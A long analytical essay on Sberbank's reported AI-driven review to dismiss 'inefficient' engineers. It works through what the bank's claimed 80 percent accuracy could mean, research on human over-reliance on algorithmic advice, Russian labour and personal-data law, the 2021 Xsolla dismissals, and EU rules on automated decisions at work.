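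A more modest and much stronger version of the reply is that low output does not show the employee is at fault until the bank has ruled out the manager and the work itself. Edward Lazear, Kathryn Shaw and Christopher Stanton studied workers in technology-based services in *The Value of Bosses* (2015). They found that replacing a boss from the bottom tenth in quality with one from the top tenth raised the output of the same team of workers by more than adding a worker to a team of nine.

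Ethan Mollick's *People and Process, Suits and Innovators* (2012) is closer to software engineering. It estimates how much of the variation in computer games' revenue is associated with differences between the individuals and companies that made them. Middle managers accounted for about 22 percent of the variation, companies for about 21 percent and designers for about 7 percent. Designers are not programmers, though, and revenue is only one measure of good work.

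None of these percentages apply to a single engineer. They describe variation within a particular group and would change if the group did. For example, if equally good engineers worked on very unequal projects, nearly all the variation would come from the projects.

For an individual, it is more useful to ask what would happen if the bank changed one thing at a time. Suppose these are the values, in millions of roubles a year, that Anna and Gleb would produce on each product:

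| Engineer | Profitable payment app | Cancelled mobile app |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 0 |
| Gleb | 4 | 0 |

Anna works on the cancelled mobile app and Gleb on the profitable payment app. A review of the value they currently produce finds 0 for Anna and 4 million for Gleb, so it selects Anna for dismissal. But her low value comes from the product. Gleb would also produce 0 in her post, while Anna would produce 10 million in his, 6 million more than he does. If the bank closes the mobile app and dismisses everyone on it, it loses the stronger of the two engineers.

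The bank sees only one figure for each engineer and has to estimate the other. Past performance elsewhere is an imperfect guide. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano studied heart surgeons who operated at more than one hospital. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved with recent practice at that hospital, but practice at other hospitals made no significant difference. Part of what looks like personal skill seems to depend on familiar colleagues, equipment and routines.

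Fixed quotas make it even harder to blame the employee. In January 2025, months before Gref described the AI review, several Sberbank subsidiaries were cutting technical staff. Charter97's *Russian Sberbank Starts Mass Lay-Offs Following Gazprom* (2025) relays a CNews interview with a department head at Ecom.tech, the group's e-commerce developer. According to this manager, the delivery service Kuper had dismissed about 200 of its 1,000 IT specialists, citing "budget savings and orders from above". Managers had to write two lists of people to dismiss, the first covering 45 percent and the second another 9 percent.

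A manager who must name 45 percent of a department will name some good engineers, unless nearly half the department is bad. Meduza's *Russia's Sberbank is laying off IT specialists from its subsidiaries en masse* (2025) covers the same round of cuts, which executives attributed to "resource optimization" and industry sources to financial trouble. No public evidence shows that the AI review played any part in these cuts, or that the review itself used a quota. But if the bank did set the 20 percent figure before the review, some employees were "inefficient" only because the bank had no budget for them.

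The bank could drop the claim about the cause and still argue for letting Anna go. If her app has no future, the bank has no other work for her, and the money is more useful elsewhere, dismissing her makes business sense even though she did nothing wrong. That is the reasoning behind redundancy, which the law treats differently from dismissal for poor performance. It doesn't justify calling Anna inefficient. It is also a weak argument for dismissing Vera, because the manager who wasted her would still be there and her replacement would probably do no better.

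### Whether the bank has other work for the person

Redeployment is easiest to rule out when many people lose their posts at once. If the bank has 100 suitable vacancies and flags 1,000 people, it could move any one of them, but 900 would still be left without a post. Sberbank made only a little over 330 AI-related hires in 2025, so if the cut removed thousands of engineers, those posts could have absorbed few of them. As with the heart surgeons, a person who moves may also lose part of what made them good.

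However, the group has nearly 300,000 employees and businesses from banking to grocery delivery, so it has more places to look for new roles for displaced staff than almost any other Russian employer. Gref has acknowledged a duty to look for them. At the September 2026 start-up summit where he spoke of thinking up new businesses for displaced staff, he also said, according to the state broadcaster's site Vesti, that any manager should be concerned above all with what happens to employees, especially in large organisations.

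Whether the cost of retraining is reasonable depends on the alternative. Suppose Anna earns 500,000 roubles a month and needs three months to learn a new job, which costs 1.5 million in pay. If the bank has to fill the new post anyway, an outsider on the same salary might cost 1 million to recruit and another 1 million in pay over the two months needed to learn the bank's systems. Anna is then the cheaper choice, even before counting any severance pay. If there is no vacancy, the bank has to invent work for her, and the argument for keeping her is much weaker.

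So a bank that relies on this premise needs to have compared the flagged people with its vacancies. Gref does not mention such a comparison in his quoted remarks from November 2025 and February 2026.

### Whether the money does more good elsewhere

AI was an obvious competing use for the money. Gref told Putin that it was "an extremely expensive toy", and the next day he told journalists that the bank's spending on it would rise from 150 billion roubles in 2025 to 350 billion in 2026. According to Interfax's *Sberbank expects to make 550 bln rubles from implementing AI solutions* (2025), he told investors in December that he expected AI to bring the bank 550 billion roubles in 2026 through individual offers to customers, better pricing, lower credit risk and lower costs.

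Gref said that practically all the planned investment would go into generative AI, the kind that produces text and code, while the payoff would come from AI as a whole, Interfax reported. The 550 billion therefore includes earnings from older systems that the bank had already paid for. Dividing 550 by 350 does not show that each rouble moved from salaries to AI brings back about 1.57, because the return on the next rouble can be much lower than the average over everything the bank has built.

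The savings may also have been small next to the AI budget. If the bank cut 6,000 engineers who each cost 5 million roubles a year (both numbers are guesses), it saved 30 billion roubles a year, or 15 percent of the planned 200 billion increase in AI spending. With group profits of 1.71 trillion roubles in 2025, Sberbank could have afforded that increase without cutting anyone. The case for dismissing Anna depends on whether the least promising AI project in the budget was worth more than the best work she could have done instead.

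It also matters whose interests the bank counts. If Anna spends four months looking for work, she loses 2 million roubles in pay, and none of that appears in Sberbank's accounts. A bank that cares only about profit can ignore her loss, apart from any damage to its reputation and the morale of the remaining staff. Gref has said that managers should care above all about what happens to their employees, which commits him to counting it.

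## What "over 80 percent accuracy" would mean for the people marked

Gref gave one number in support of the review. According to Particle.news, he told reporters that a team of human experts "reviewed the AI assessments and found over 80% accuracy". The quoted words are the aggregator's English paraphrase of what Gref said in Russian. Neither The Moscow Times nor www1.ru mentions the figure in its coverage of the November plan.

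The translation matters because the Russian word *tochnost* means accuracy in general in everyday use, but Russian texts on machine learning also use it for precision, a different measure. The news agency Prime quoted Gref using the word in September 2026, when he talked about how well AI agents perform. If he also used it in November 2025, "over 80%" could refer to accuracy or precision.

### Three readings of the figure

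Suppose Sberbank reviewed 10,000 engineers, of whom 2,000 were ineffective by the bank's own definition. The base rate, the share of the whole group that is ineffective, is then 20 percent. Accuracy is the share of all 10,000 verdicts that are right, including verdicts that an engineer is doing fine. Precision is the share of engineers flagged as ineffective who actually are. Precision matters more to an engineer who was flagged, because accuracy also counts thousands of verdicts on engineers who were not.

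Even random choice would be fairly accurate here. A system that picked 2,000 engineers at random would on average mark 400 ineffective engineers and 1,600 effective ones, and it would miss the other 1,600 ineffective engineers. It would be wrong about 3,200 people and right about 6,800, so its accuracy would be 68 percent and its precision 20 percent.

On the simplest reading of Gref's claim (A), the experts reviewed the flags and agreed with 80 percent of them. If the system flagged 2,000 engineers and the experts were right, 400 of those engineers were flagged by mistake.

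On another reading (B), the system is right 80 percent of the time for both effective and ineffective engineers. It flags 1,600 of the 2,000 ineffective engineers, but also a fifth of the 8,000 effective ones, another 1,600. Half of its 3,200 flags are wrong because effective engineers outnumber ineffective ones four to one. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 were ineffective, it would flag 800 of them and 1,800 effective engineers.

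Gref could also have meant (C) that 80 percent of all verdicts were right. A system that flagged nobody would reach 80 percent, because it would be right about the 8,000 effective engineers. A system that flagged 2,000 people with the same overall accuracy would flag 1,000 of them wrongly.

| Reading | Engineers flagged | Flagged wrongly | Ineffective but missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
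| A: experts agreed with 80% of flags | 2,000 | 400 | 400 | 80% |
| B: right about 80% of each kind | 3,200 | 1,600 | 400 | 50% |
| B, if only 1,000 are ineffective | 2,600 | 1,800 | 200 | 31% |
| C: 80% of all verdicts right, 2,000 flagged | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| C, if the system flags nobody | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | none |

Reading B is hard to reconcile with a 20 percent cut. A system that wrongly flags a fifth of effective engineers will flag 20 percent of the workforce if everyone is effective, and more if anyone is not. So if it flagged exactly 20 percent, every flag was wrong. But "over 80 percent" could mean a higher accuracy. At 90 percent, a system that flagged 2,000 of the 10,000 would be right about 1,125 of them and wrong about 875. Sberbank may also have cut only some of the people the system flagged.

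Reading A is the most likely, because a bank planning a cut has an obvious reason to check the names on the list and much less reason to check thousands of people whose jobs are safe. It is also the reading most favorable to the bank, but even if it is correct, up to one in five flagged engineers are on the list by mistake.

### What the experts checked

The experts may have been checking the system's verdicts on projects. Suppose it proposed closing 100 projects with 2,000 posts between them, and the experts disagreed with it on 20 of them. The system would be 80 percent accurate about projects, but its mistakes would affect 400 posts if those 20 projects were of average size, and 1,000 if they had 50 posts each.

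The number of verdicts the experts checked matters too. If they agreed with 41 of 50 flags, that is 82 percent, but with so small a sample the true rate could easily be anywhere from 69 to 90 percent. For 2,000 flags, that would mean about 200 to 600 mistakes.

A wrong flag doesn't lead to a job loss if someone catches it in time. If the experts checked all 2,000 flags and the bank dropped the 400 they rejected, the 80 percent describes only the list before those corrections. But if they checked 100, found 20 mistakes and corrected those, about 380 mistakes remained among the other 1,900. It is unclear from Gref's reported remark which of these happened.

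### Why agreement with experts is not the same as being right

The calculation for reading A assumed that the experts were right. Suppose instead that half of the 2,000 flags were wrong, and that the experts confirmed all 1,000 correct flags but also 600 of the wrong ones. They would have agreed with 1,600 of the 2,000 flags, or 80 percent, although the precision was only 50 percent.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the term over-reliance for accepting wrong AI advice, as these experts do, and under-reliance for rejecting correct advice. Under-reliance would make the accuracy figure too low instead. If all 2,000 flags were correct and the experts spared 400 weak engineers because they liked them, they would again report 80 percent.

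Over-reliance is more of a danger if the experts saw the system's verdict before forming their own. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) points out that when work arrives already scored, the reviewer's task can shift from making an assessment to interpreting or contesting one. This can help by directing attention to odd cases, but it can also limit the review to what the system measured. An expert who receives Vera's file with the note "five tickets in three months" will probably check the number, while one who receives only her name might ask her colleagues what she does all day.

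Hiding the system's verdict from the experts doesn't help if they use the same criteria as the system. If both judge engineers by tickets closed, both will mark Vera as ineffective, and their agreement will count as evidence of accuracy. The experts need information the system lacked, for example from conversations with people who depend on the engineer's work.

Sberbank also cannot observe what a dismissed engineer would have done by staying. Banks have the same problem with loans, since they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. A bank could get some of this evidence by keeping 100 randomly chosen flagged engineers for a year, without telling their managers about the flag, and comparing their work with that of unflagged engineers. At the guessed cost of 5 million roubles an engineer, this would cost 500 million roubles, about 0.03 percent of the group's 2025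 profit, and the bank would get a year's work in return. The experiment would show only how these engineers did in their old posts, not whether they would have done better elsewhere.

### How far people follow a machine's advice

Kyra Wilson and colleagues tested whether people defer to AI when hiring in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They had 528 people choose between applicants for 16 occupations, using CVs of matched quality and recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without AI, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 percent of the time. *BiasLab* (2026) cites this result as evidence that a model's preferences influence human decisions.

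The 90 percent figure is the top of the range, and because the applicants were equally good, following the advice did not lower the quality of participants' choices. The result is therefore most relevant to engineers near the cut-off, where the evidence is balanced and the system's verdict can change the decision. It is weaker evidence of whether an expert would approve the dismissal of someone who was obviously good.

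Better AI can lead people to check its output less carefully. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters 44 CVs each to assess with the help of AI of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI, because they spent less time on each CV and followed the AI's recommendation more often. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) cites two newer studies in which people gave algorithmic predictions too much weight, especially when the system seemed accurate. If Sberbank told its experts beforehand that the system was very good, they probably checked its results less carefully.

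People don't always defer to algorithms, though. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to make forecasts, such as how well MBA students would do. Participants who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat human forecasters. Sberbank's experts may have included engineers who knew how such systems fail, or who disliked helping to dismiss colleagues. These experiments can't establish how the bank's experts behaved, but if the experts saw the verdicts first, their agreement more likely overstates the system's precision than understates it.

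Adding a human does not necessarily improve the decision either. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) concludes from this that beating unaided humans is a weaker standard than beating the best available arrangement. For a staff review, that means testing the managers alone, the system alone, and the two together.

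### The fair comparison is with managers

Without the AI system, Sberbank would presumably have asked managers whom to dismiss, and managers make many mistakes too. Psychologists measure this by having two supervisors rate the same employee and calculating the correlation between the ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement. Chockalingam Viswesvaran, Deniz Ones and Frank Schmidt found a correlation of 0.52 in a 1996 review of many studies. A 2024 review of 132 samples by You Zhou and colleagues found 0.65.

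To apply these correlations to the same kind of list as before, suppose that ratings follow a bell curve and one manager names the lowest-rated 2,000 of 10,000 engineers. If a second manager's ratings have a correlation of 0.65 with the first's, their separate lists would share only about 1,060 people. With a correlation of 0.52, they would share about 900.

If we judge names against the average rating that a very large number of managers would give, then about 1,300 of the 2,000 names picked by one manager are right at a correlation of 0.65, and about 1,160 at 0.52. That is a precision of roughly 58 to 65 percent. The accuracy is 83 to 86 percent, so a single ordinary manager could also claim to be "over 80 percent accurate".

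So whether the AI system was better than a manager depends on the reading. If its precision was 80 percent (reading A), it would wrongly flag 400 engineers, fewer than the 700 to 840 a manager would wrongly name. If its accuracy was 80 percent and it flagged 2,000 engineers (reading C), it would wrongly flag 1,000, more than the manager.

Even under reading A, the comparison may make the system look better than it is, because the bank's experts reviewed existing assessments, while the supervisors in these studies generally rated employees independently. Two managers would also agree more often if the second started from the first one's list. The estimate for managers treats their shared opinion as the truth, so if managers in general undervalue quiet engineers, averaging more of their ratings will not correct the mistake.

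Gref's argument that AI is independent has some merit here. Steven Scullen, Michael Mount and Maynard Goff (2000) studied ratings of about 4,500 managers by their bosses, peers and subordinates. They found that raters' personal tendencies accounted for more than half of the variation in the ratings, and the managers' performance accounted for about a quarter or less. If an AI system applies the same standard to everyone, a person's rating no longer depends on whether their boss is strict or lenient.

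But a mistake in a standard applied to every team affects every team. If one manager overlooks the value of reviewing colleagues' code, one team loses an engineer like Vera, while other managers keep theirs. A system that doesn't count this work can flag every such engineer in the bank. That may do more harm than the same number of scattered mistakes, because the bank could lose most of its reviewers at once.

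People can also be fairer than software. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searching the CV database, AI matching, and a combination of both. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those from AI alone, and more deliberation by people led to fairer results. Finding candidates differs from choosing whom to dismiss, but the study is a reason to check whether some groups are wrongly flagged more often than others.

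### What Sberbank would have to publish

In the September 2026 speech, Gref said that AI agents now carried out tasks reliably, but that how far to trust them with complex ones was "a big question" that each company should decide for itself by assessing the risks. In a staff review, the main risks are dismissing good engineers and keeping bad ones, and a single accuracy figure does not show how often either happens.

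The most useful evidence would be a blind check. Sberbank could randomly select 250 flagged engineers and 250 unflagged ones, mix their files, remove the system's verdicts and give each file to two experts working separately. Suppose the experts judged 200 of the flagged engineers and 25 of the unflagged ones ineffective. If the system had flagged 2,000 of 10,000 engineers, the bank could estimate that 400 flags were wrong and that the system had missed 800 ineffective engineers among the 8,000 it passed. The precision would be 80 percent and the accuracy 88 percent.

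To make the result meaningful, the bank would have to publish:

- whether the verdicts were about people, posts or projects, and what "ineffective" meant;
- how many verdicts there were, how many were flags, and how many flagged people lost their jobs;
- how the experts chose the cases they checked, and whether they saw the system's verdict first;
- how often the experts agreed with the system on flagged and unflagged cases, and with one another;
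- what the bank did with the flags they rejected;
- how well managers' own lists did in the same check.

The bank could publish these numbers without naming any employee or revealing the formula behind the scores, so publishing them would not make the system much easier to game. If the check took place as Gref described it, the bank already has some of them, because the experts had to count how many assessments they reviewed and how many they accepted to arrive at "over 80 percent."

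## Who decides on a dismissal: human review and the law

Whether the human experts could take people off the list matters more to a flagged engineer than how accurate the system was, and it can also affect whether a dismissal is lawful.

### Three ways to share the decision

An employer can limit AI to informing a manager's decision. The manager considers the system's figures alongside other evidence, such as conversations with colleagues, and has to make a case for dismissing an employee. If the manager does nothing, the employee keeps their job.

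An employer can also have the system propose dismissals for a person to approve. Vera's name then appears on a list, and she loses her job unless somebody objects. Or the employer can let the system decide, so that a flag leads straight to a dismissal notice without anyone reviewing the case.

The time reviewers have is a good clue to how much they really decide. A person who spends five minutes on each of 2,000 files needs 167 hours, or about four working weeks. At two hours a file, enough to read some code and call a colleague, the same job takes 4,000 hours, or about two years. A person given one month for the job can do little more than check that the names and numbers match. People also tend to follow a system's advice when they see it first, as the hiring experiments showed.

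Particle.news's summary of Gref's remarks best fits the middle arrangement, in which AI proposes dismissals and people approve them. In www1.ru's account, the system selects the employees, which could also mean that the software decides. The Moscow Times's version fits all three arrangements.

It is unknown whether the experts could overrule the system, whether the engineers' own managers had a say, or whether anyone asked the engineers to explain their results.

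Formally, a Russian employer cannot leave a dismissal decision to software. The employer, or someone the employer has authorised, must decide, as the lawyer Sergei Zhorin said in Life.ru's *Нейросеть вам не начальник* (2026). A person therefore signs the dismissal order in any case, but the signature shows only who is responsible, not whether that person considered the employee's work.

### The grounds for dismissal

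Russia's Labour Code does not allow an employer to dismiss someone simply for being "inefficient". Article 81 lists the grounds for dismissal, and two of them are close to what Gref described.

Under Russian law, an employer can dismiss an employee for redundancy without proving that the person worked badly. It can also dismiss an employee whose qualifications are insufficient for the job, but it must prove this through a formal assessment called an attestation. On either ground, the employer must first try to move the employee to another suitable vacancy, including a lower-paid one.

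Under Article 81, an employer can also dismiss someone who repeatedly fails to do their duties without good reason and already has a disciplinary penalty. This might eventually apply to Gleb if he ignores his assignments, but producing half as much as his teammates is not in itself a breach of duty.

Redundancy comes with further rules:

- Under Article 179, employees with higher productivity and qualifications have priority to stay. If these are equal, the employer must favour certain groups, such as people with two or more dependants.
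- Under Article 180, the employer must warn each employee personally, in writing, at least two months ahead. An employee can agree in writing to go sooner, in return for pay for the rest of the notice period.
- Under Article 178, a redundant employee receives a month's average earnings as severance pay. If the search for work continues, the employer also pays for a second month and, in exceptional cases, a third.

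Gref told Putin about the cut on 19 November and promised to finish it by 1 January. To make anyone redundant by that date with full notice, Sberbank had to warn them by about 1 November. Either the bank had already notified the affected staff when Gref spoke, or they left early with compensation or by some other route.

*Основные изменения в трудовом законодательстве в 2026 году* (2026), a list by the Russian legal database КонсультантПлюс, includes two amendments that affect these articles, but neither concerns AI and both came too late for the 2025 cut. From 1 September 2026, employees who return to their employer after mobilised military service join the groups that Article 179 favours when productivity and qualifications are equal. The other amendment widens the ground for dismissing people who steal or destroy property at work.

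Eleonora Kavshar, who chairs the labour committee of the Duma, the lower house of parliament, said on 30 November 2026 that the Labour Code contains no ground for dismissing someone because of AI (*Депутат Кавшар*, Parlamentskaya Gazeta, 2026). She is correct, but this protects employees less than it seems to, because an employer who abolishes a post when software takes over the work can use the ordinary redundancy ground, which does not depend on why the employer needs fewer people.

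### The rules on automated decisions

Two other provisions limit how an employer can choose whom to dismiss. Article 86 of the Labour Code bars employers from basing decisions that affect an employee's interests on personal data obtained solely through automated processing or by electronic means. Article 16 of the personal data law, 152-FZ, prohibits basing decisions with legal consequences for a person solely on automated processing of their data. This version of Article 16 was current on 14 November 2025, five days before Gref's announcement.

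Article 16 makes an exception if the person has consented in writing, or if another federal law allows such a decision and protects the person's rights. The organisation must then explain how it makes the decision and what the consequences may be, give the person a chance to object, and answer any objection within 30 days. Article 86 has no exception for consent, so a bank that collected signed consent forms from all its engineers could satisfy Article 16 and still break the Labour Code.

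The two articles also differ in that Article 16 concerns how the employer reached the decision, while Article 86 concerns the evidence behind it. If a reviewer approves Vera's dismissal after reading only the note "five tickets in three months", the bank can argue that Article 16 does not apply because a person made the decision. Its case under Article 86 is weaker because the reviewer relied only on processed data. If the reviewer also spoke to three colleagues who depend on Vera's work, the bank would have a stronger case under both articles.

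Read very literally, Article 86 could cover even the records of an electronic door pass. A more sensible reading is that an employer may use such records but needs other evidence too. The main weakness of both articles is that neither specifies how much human judgment is enough.

Under Article 14 of 152-FZ, Vera can ask the bank what data about her it processes, where the data came from, and why and how it uses them. The bank normally has ten working days to reply. She can also demand that it correct incomplete data, for example by adding her code reviews. But the article does not expressly entitle her to the weights in a scoring formula. Article 16 requires the bank to explain how it makes decisions that rest solely on automated processing, so a bank that says its managers decide owes her less of an explanation.

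The legal scholar Ivan Krylov argues in *Искусственный интеллект и проблема прозрачности автоматизированного принятия решений в сфере труда* (2023) that employees have a legitimate interest in the transparency of automated personnel decisions, because such decisions can harm their rights. Vera, for example, can't challenge a mistake in her score if she doesn't know the score exists.

### A closed project and an individual flag

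Anna works on the cancelled mobile app. If the AI system looked only at the app's budget and number of customers, it processed none of her personal data, and neither Article 16 nor Article 86 prevents the bank from closing the project. The bank can abolish the posts and dismiss the staff on the ground of redundancy.

The bank still has to choose people lawfully. Suppose the department has 20 identical posts for mobile developers, eight on Anna's app and twelve on the profitable payment app where Gleb works, and the bank abolishes eight of the 20. Under Article 179 it should compare all 20 developers, and if Anna is more productive and better qualified than Gleb, she has the stronger claim to stay. If the bank follows the rule properly, it won't dismiss the better engineer because her product failed.

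The bank might avoid that comparison by arguing that the two teams have different posts with different duties. If it abolishes every post of Anna's kind, there is nobody to compare her with. The law still requires the bank to offer her suitable vacancies in the same area, a step Gref did not mention. This duty covers only jobs at her own employer, so the bank does not have to offer her jobs at its subsidiaries, which are separate companies.

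Vera's project continues, but the AI system has flagged her personally. The flag could prompt an attestation, but the bank can't dismiss her for insufficient qualifications without conducting one under its own written rules. The people who conduct it have to assess whether she can do her job, and a low ticket count is poor evidence that she can't. If they ask her to design a large system, she may turn out to be the most qualified person in the department.

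The bank could instead abolish Vera's post and call her redundant. It might then use her score as evidence of low productivity when comparing her with colleagues, though Article 86 prevents it from relying on the score alone. The reduction also has to be real. If the bank hires someone a month later to do the same work under the same job title, Vera can argue in court that it used redundancy as a pretext. An employee has a month to challenge a dismissal, and the employer has to prove that it had a lawful ground and followed the procedure. If the employer fails, the court can order it to take the employee back and pay lost wages.

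Gref's phrase about cutting jobs for inefficient employees combines these two cases. Sberbank had no legal reason to call employees inefficient if it was abolishing posts it no longer needed, and redundancy was the wrong procedure if it was removing people for poor work.

### Why leaving by agreement avoids most of this

Under Article 78 of the Labour Code, the employer and the employee can end the contract at any time by agreement. The article requires no reason, notice, severance pay, attestation, offer of vacancies or comparison with colleagues. Any payment depends on what the two sides negotiate.

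Managers at the music service Zvuk reportedly offered this route in 2026. The table uses Anna's salary of 500,000 roubles a month and the terms that employees described to CNews.

| Route | Pay while still working | Payment on leaving | Further pay if she finds no job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy with full notice | 1 million | 0.5 million | up to 1 million |
| Agreement, leaving almost at once | almost none | 0.5 to 1 million | none |
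| Agreement, working another month | 0.5 million | about 1 million | none |

The better agreement would pay Anna 1.5 million roubles, the minimum she would receive through redundancy, and she would work a month less. It is a good offer if she expects to find a job quickly. Otherwise, she gives up as much as 1 million roubles, her right to see the vacancies, and her claim to keep her job ahead of a weaker colleague.

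Employees may still sign an agreement to leave, because refusing can look worse. A manager can hint at a hostile attestation or a bad reference, and few people want to spend months in court against someone whose reference they may need. Someone who resigns can usually withdraw the resignation during the notice period, but cancelling a signed agreement requires the consent of both sides, under guidance that Russia's Supreme Court gave judges in 2004. An employee who signed under pressure can go to court, but needs evidence of the pressure.

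The agreement also makes the rules on automated decisions much harder to use. Even if software alone chose Vera, her contract ends because she and the bank both signed the agreement. She could argue that the bank's decision to approach her already affected her interests, but that claim is much less direct than a challenge to a dismissal order.

It is not known how many of Sberbank's engineers left this way. If most did, a lack of lawsuits would be very weak evidence that the bank chose the right people.

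### What officials and unions have said

The only official reaction in The Moscow Times's account of the announcement came from Putin, who made a retort about badly managed employees but did not question whether the cut was legal.

Union and parliamentary statements from 2026 are about AI and employment in general, not Sberbank. At the Duma discussion where Kavshar spoke, Nina Kuzmina, deputy head of the Federation of Independent Trade Unions of Russia, said that employers do dismiss people because of AI but record other reasons. According to *Увольнять с работы из-за внедрения ИИ предложили запретить* (2026), Parlamentskaya Gazeta's report of the discussion, she said the usual ones were redundancy, mutual agreement and the employee's own wish. She wanted official statistics to include AI as a reason for dismissal, because the state cannot plan retraining without knowing how many people need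 it.

Her point is also a problem for anyone who wants to ban such dismissals, because employers could still record them as "by agreement."

Life.ru's *Чтобы прогресс не шёл по головам* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Duma deputy Kaplan Panesh proposed barring employers from replacing more than 10 percent of their staff with AI in a year. Much would depend on how the law defined staff, since Sberbank's cut was twice that limit as a share of its engineers, but the whole group's headcount fell by only 5.3 percent. The limit would also not cover an employer that uses AI to choose whom to dismiss but gives none of their work to AI.

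Putin signed a Russian law on AI in July 2026, but Kavshar said it does not cover employment. According to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Путин подписал закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026), the law's mandatory requirements apply only to large foundation models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Developers build other AI products on these general-purpose models. The newspaper gives 1 March 2027 as the main starting date, while the technology site iXBT.com gives 1 September.

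On 25 June 2026, the Ministry of Digital Development removed an earlier draft's provisions on users' rights, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Russia* (2026). Those provisions concerned people who sell goods or provide services, so they would probably have helped a bank's customers more than its engineers.

### The Xsolla dismissals of 2021

Sberbank was not the first Russian employer to attribute a large cut to an analysis of employees' data. In August 2021 the games payment company Xsolla dismissed employees, mainly at its office in Perm, a city near the Urals. The Bell's *Top tech company uses AI to fire 30% of workforce* puts the number dismissed at 147 out of roughly 500, and reports that staff had not known about the AI system that assessed them.

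Xsolla's founder and chief executive, Alexander Agapitov, told the 150 employees by email that they were being dismissed. Game World Observer published a translation in *Xsolla fires 150 employees using big data and AI analysis* (2021). He wrote that his "big data team" had analysed their activity in the task tracker Jira, the document system Confluence, email, chats, documents and dashboards, and had marked them as unengaged and unproductive. He added that they had not always been at their workplace when working remotely. PocketGamer.biz's *Xsolla lays off 150 staff members, CEO tweet sparks further outrage* quotes him as telling them, "I truly believe that Xsolla is not for you".

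The analysis measured how much people used the company's software, which is an even weaker guide to their value than the number of code changes they make. Someone who writes long chat messages all day would look more engaged than someone who spends the day solving a hard problem on paper.

WN Hub's *Xsolla laid off about 150 employees* reports that the letter soon leaked and the company confirmed it was genuine. Agapitov then held an open video press conference, where he said the company had made the cuts because it was no longer growing by 40 percent, according to WN Hub's *Xsolla attributed the layoffs to a slowdown in growth*. The two explanations are compatible if slower growth was the reason to cut and the data analysis determined who would go. In that case, Xsolla had a business reason for the dismissals and did not need to tell 150 people that they were unproductive.

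PocketGamer.biz also cites a Forbes Russia interview suggesting that about 60 of those who received the letter might stay. If Xsolla kept all 60 because the analysis had misjudged them, at most 59 percent of the 147 flags were right. It may have kept some for other reasons, such as work that nobody else could finish. Either way, Xsolla appears to have reconsidered many cases only after sending the letter, too late to spare those employees the accusation.

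### How the rules differ in the European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is much like Article 16 of the Russian law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Where an employer relies on the contract or on consent, the employee can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a person step in.

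European courts have partly settled when a decision is "solely" automated. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could avoid the rule because it did not decide on the loan, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

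An engineer could make the same argument against an employer whose managers nearly always follow a score. The argument is strongest if an outside company supplies the score. When the employer both calculates the score and acts on it, the employee can already hold it responsible for the whole process, so the gap that worried the court is smaller.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case closer to a staff review. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers over suspected fraud, which ended their work for the company. In 2021, a lower court had accepted Uber's explanation that employees in its risk team made these decisions. The appeal court did not accept it, because Uber had not shown that those employees did much more than a symbolic act, or what qualifications they had, and nobody had interviewed the drivers about the accusations. The court concluded that the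 deactivations were automated decisions and that Uber had to give the drivers information about how it had reached them.

By that standard, Gref's remark that experts checked the AI system's assessments would not be enough. A European employer would have to show what the experts knew, what they did in each case and whether they could overrule the system. Even then, the GDPR governs only how the employer uses data. Whether the employer has a good reason to dismiss someone is mainly a matter for each country's employment law.

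The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if employers use it to monitor and evaluate workers or to decide on promotion and dismissal. Employers will have to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before they start using the system. Anyone significantly affected by a decision will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Once they apply, an EU employer that assesses its staff with software they don't know about, as Xsolla did, will break the law even if it dismisses no one.

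## Whether AI caused the cut

Rules on automated decisions cover how an employer chooses who leaves, but not why it wants fewer people. In his quoted remarks from November 2025 and February 2026, Gref does not say that Sberbank needed fewer engineers because AI now writes the code, though many readers of the story will have assumed this.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"AI caused the cut" could mean any of these:

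- Selection: AI chose who would go.
- Substitution: AI did work that engineers used to do, so the bank needed fewer of them.
- Funding: the bank was spending so much on AI that it had to save money elsewhere.
- AI washing: the bank cut jobs for other reasons and presented the cuts as the result of AI.

One way to tell these explanations apart is to imagine the same year without AI. If AI was used only to choose whom to cut, managers would have drawn up the list instead, and about as many engineers might have left, though not all the same ones. If the cause was substitution or funding, more engineers would have kept their jobs. If it was AI washing, only the announcement would have been different.

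Selection can be true alongside any of the others, as it apparently was at Xsolla, because it concerns who left rather than how many.

The claims also lead to different predictions:

| Claim | Who leaves | When | Whom the bank hires afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | People with low scores or on badly rated projects, whether or not AI can do their work | Soon after the review | Possibly the same kinds of engineers |
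| Substitution | People whose tasks AI does well, such as routine coding and testing | After engineers have adopted the tools | Few people for routine coding, more to direct and check AI |
| Funding | People whose work earns least for what it costs | Shortly before or during the rise in AI spending | AI specialists |
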